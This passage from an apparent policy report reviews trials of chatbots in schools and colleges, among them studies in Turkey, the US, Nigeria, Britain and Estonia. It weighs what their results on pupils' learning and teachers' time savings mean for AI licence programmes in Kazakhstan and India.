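| **Plain chatbot** | 48% more | 17% lower |
| **Tutor version** | 127% more | No difference |

The 17 per cent is relative to the score of pupils who practised alone, so if they averaged 60 marks out of 100, users of the plain chatbot would have averaged about 50.

The plain chatbot would solve a problem if a pupil asked, while the tutor version gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answer. These safeguards seem to have removed the harm, but pupils who had solved more than twice as many practice problems still did no better on the test. Practice scores are therefore poor evidence of learning when a chatbot is helping. Pupils' own impressions are also unreliable, because those who had used AI overestimated what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

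By contrast, an American experiment with older students found that those allowed to use AI got higher test scores. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. In a randomly chosen half of the sessions, students could use AI and were given a ChatGPT account. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second.

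These gains equal 0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations. The larger one would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 39th place. But the same-day test had only five questions, so a gain of 7.2 points is about a third of an extra correct answer per student, on average.

When students wrote essays a week later without AI, graders also rated the work of those who had used it in the first session 0.24 standard deviations higher than the work of those who had not.

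How the students used the chatbot helps reconcile the two trials. Contractor and Reyes read the ChatGPT logs and found that 61 per cent of AI users worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while only 9 per cent had it do the work for them. Those 9 per cent handed in better essays on the day but had lost their advantage a week later. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so part of this difference may come from differences between the students themselves. The undergraduates also knew that they would face a test alone and that their performance would affect their payment, so they had less temptation to ask for the answers than a 15-year-old with a page of equations.

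In the World Bank paper *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied Nigerian after-school English classes in which secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then built on OpenAI's GPT-4, with a teacher guiding them. After six weeks, pupils in the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than a randomly chosen comparison group. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI.

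This is a good result for six weeks, but the comparison pupils got no extra English classes, so the gain reflects the extra hours of English and the teacher's attention as well as the chatbot. An ordinary after-school class might have achieved some of it. In *ChatGPT Killed Homework. Can AI Tutors Save Learning in India?*, Ranjan (2026) takes this trial and others in Ghana and India as a sign that AI tutors could help fill gaps in Indian education. The Nigerian programme supports this view mainly for schools that can also supply the computers and the teacher.

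A British trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi also used close supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 165 pupils at five secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message that Google's teaching model drafted before a pupil saw it. They approved 76.4 per cent with at most a tiny edit, and pupils tutored this way did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor. The trial was small, and the companies were testing their own product. It also did not test how the remaining messages would have affected pupils if nobody had checked them.

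OpenAI has tested study mode, the setting that its Indian partners were to promote. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in sessions of about 40 minutes, using either study mode or ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube. In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15 per cent higher. In neuroscience, where technical problems cut into some students' study time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports both results and adds that what matters is whether gains last.

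In the same article, OpenAI describes a set of measures it is testing with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. Software labels and grades the students' conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers can combine these labels and grades with exam results. The measures would be of limited use in Kazakhstan's schools, where only teachers have the accounts.

In a later experiment with more than 1,000 students at Bocconi University in Italy, those with ChatGPT produced better work on a real assignment, according to OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking*. Pupils in Turkey also produced better work while they had the chatbot, but such gains don't show what students have learned. Measuring that requires a later task without ChatGPT.

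The largest body of data comes from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, which asked about chatbots in 2025. *What AI is doing to how children learn* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that, among 760,000 students, those who had a chatbot write for them scored lower, unless their lessons had taught them to check its output. Nurbek, the Kazakh science minister, said in Piedra's *Kazakhstan's Education Chief Turns to Sci-Fi to Explain His AI Vision* (2026) that the gap in science was about a year of schooling. He rightly added that this is a correlation. Pupils who are already behind may be more likely to have a chatbot write their homework.

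### How far these results apply to Kazakhstan and India

The trials with pupils are weak evidence about teachers, who are the main users in both countries' schools. When a Kazakh teacher drafts a worksheet with ChatGPT Edu, her pupils still have to solve the problems themselves. The Turkish result is therefore no reason to withhold licences from teachers, nor are the gains in Nigeria a reason to expect better marks in Kazakhstan. The English trials measured preparation time and the quality of materials, but not what pupils learned. Teachers might use the 49 minutes saved to help a struggling pupil, do other paperwork or go home earlier, which would also be a good outcome.

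The evidence on pupils applies more directly to India's colleges, where students were to get ChatGPT Go and some now have ChatGPT Edu. The American undergraduates are closest in age to these students, but they attended a selective private college, studied in English and had a supervisor in the room. An engineering student with a problem sheet due the next morning may behave more like the Turkish pupils.

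All these trials used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 in the Turkish experiment and GPT-4o in the American one. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so teachers should spend less time correcting drafts, and the time saved may well be larger now. The effect on pupils is harder to predict, because a better model explains better but also solves more of the homework. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT, but that is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

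Newer models have not ended the worry about effortless answers. FutureEd reports on *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on pupils' maths. Rismanchian, a researcher interviewed about it, fears that the same "cognitive surrender" is happening in writing and science.

Language could reduce the savings, particularly in Kazakh. The English teachers got materials in English, the language in which the tools work best. OpenAI's Kazakh partners are working on the problem, and Astana TV's *Енді Chat Gpt қазақ тілінде қатесіз жауап береді* (2026) says in its headline that ChatGPT will now answer in Kazakh without mistakes. But the article's 98 per cent accuracy figure is for turning speech into text, which doesn't measure how well a model writes Kazakh. The results from Karnataka are more encouraging, because teachers there reported savings with a tool that works in Kannada.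 However, teachers and AI had prepared the tool's lesson plans together in advance, which is more help than teachers get when they start from scratch in ChatGPT.

Training may matter as much as the model. The English teachers who saved 31 per cent had a guide written for the purpose, and the Nigerian pupils had a teacher with them. The general AI course that many Kazakh teachers have taken probably helps them less than either. In the Aila trial, the teachers who saved the most were new to the job, less sure of their subject or more confident with technology. If that holds in Kazakhstan, schools with few licences might do well to offer them first to new teachers and to those covering a subject outside their own.

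The longest of these randomised trials lasted ten weeks, whereas the Kazakh licences are supposed to last three years. Over that time, savings could grow as teachers build up a stock of good prompts and materials, or shrink as the novelty wears off. A decline is a real possibility, since use of Aila fell after only a few weeks.
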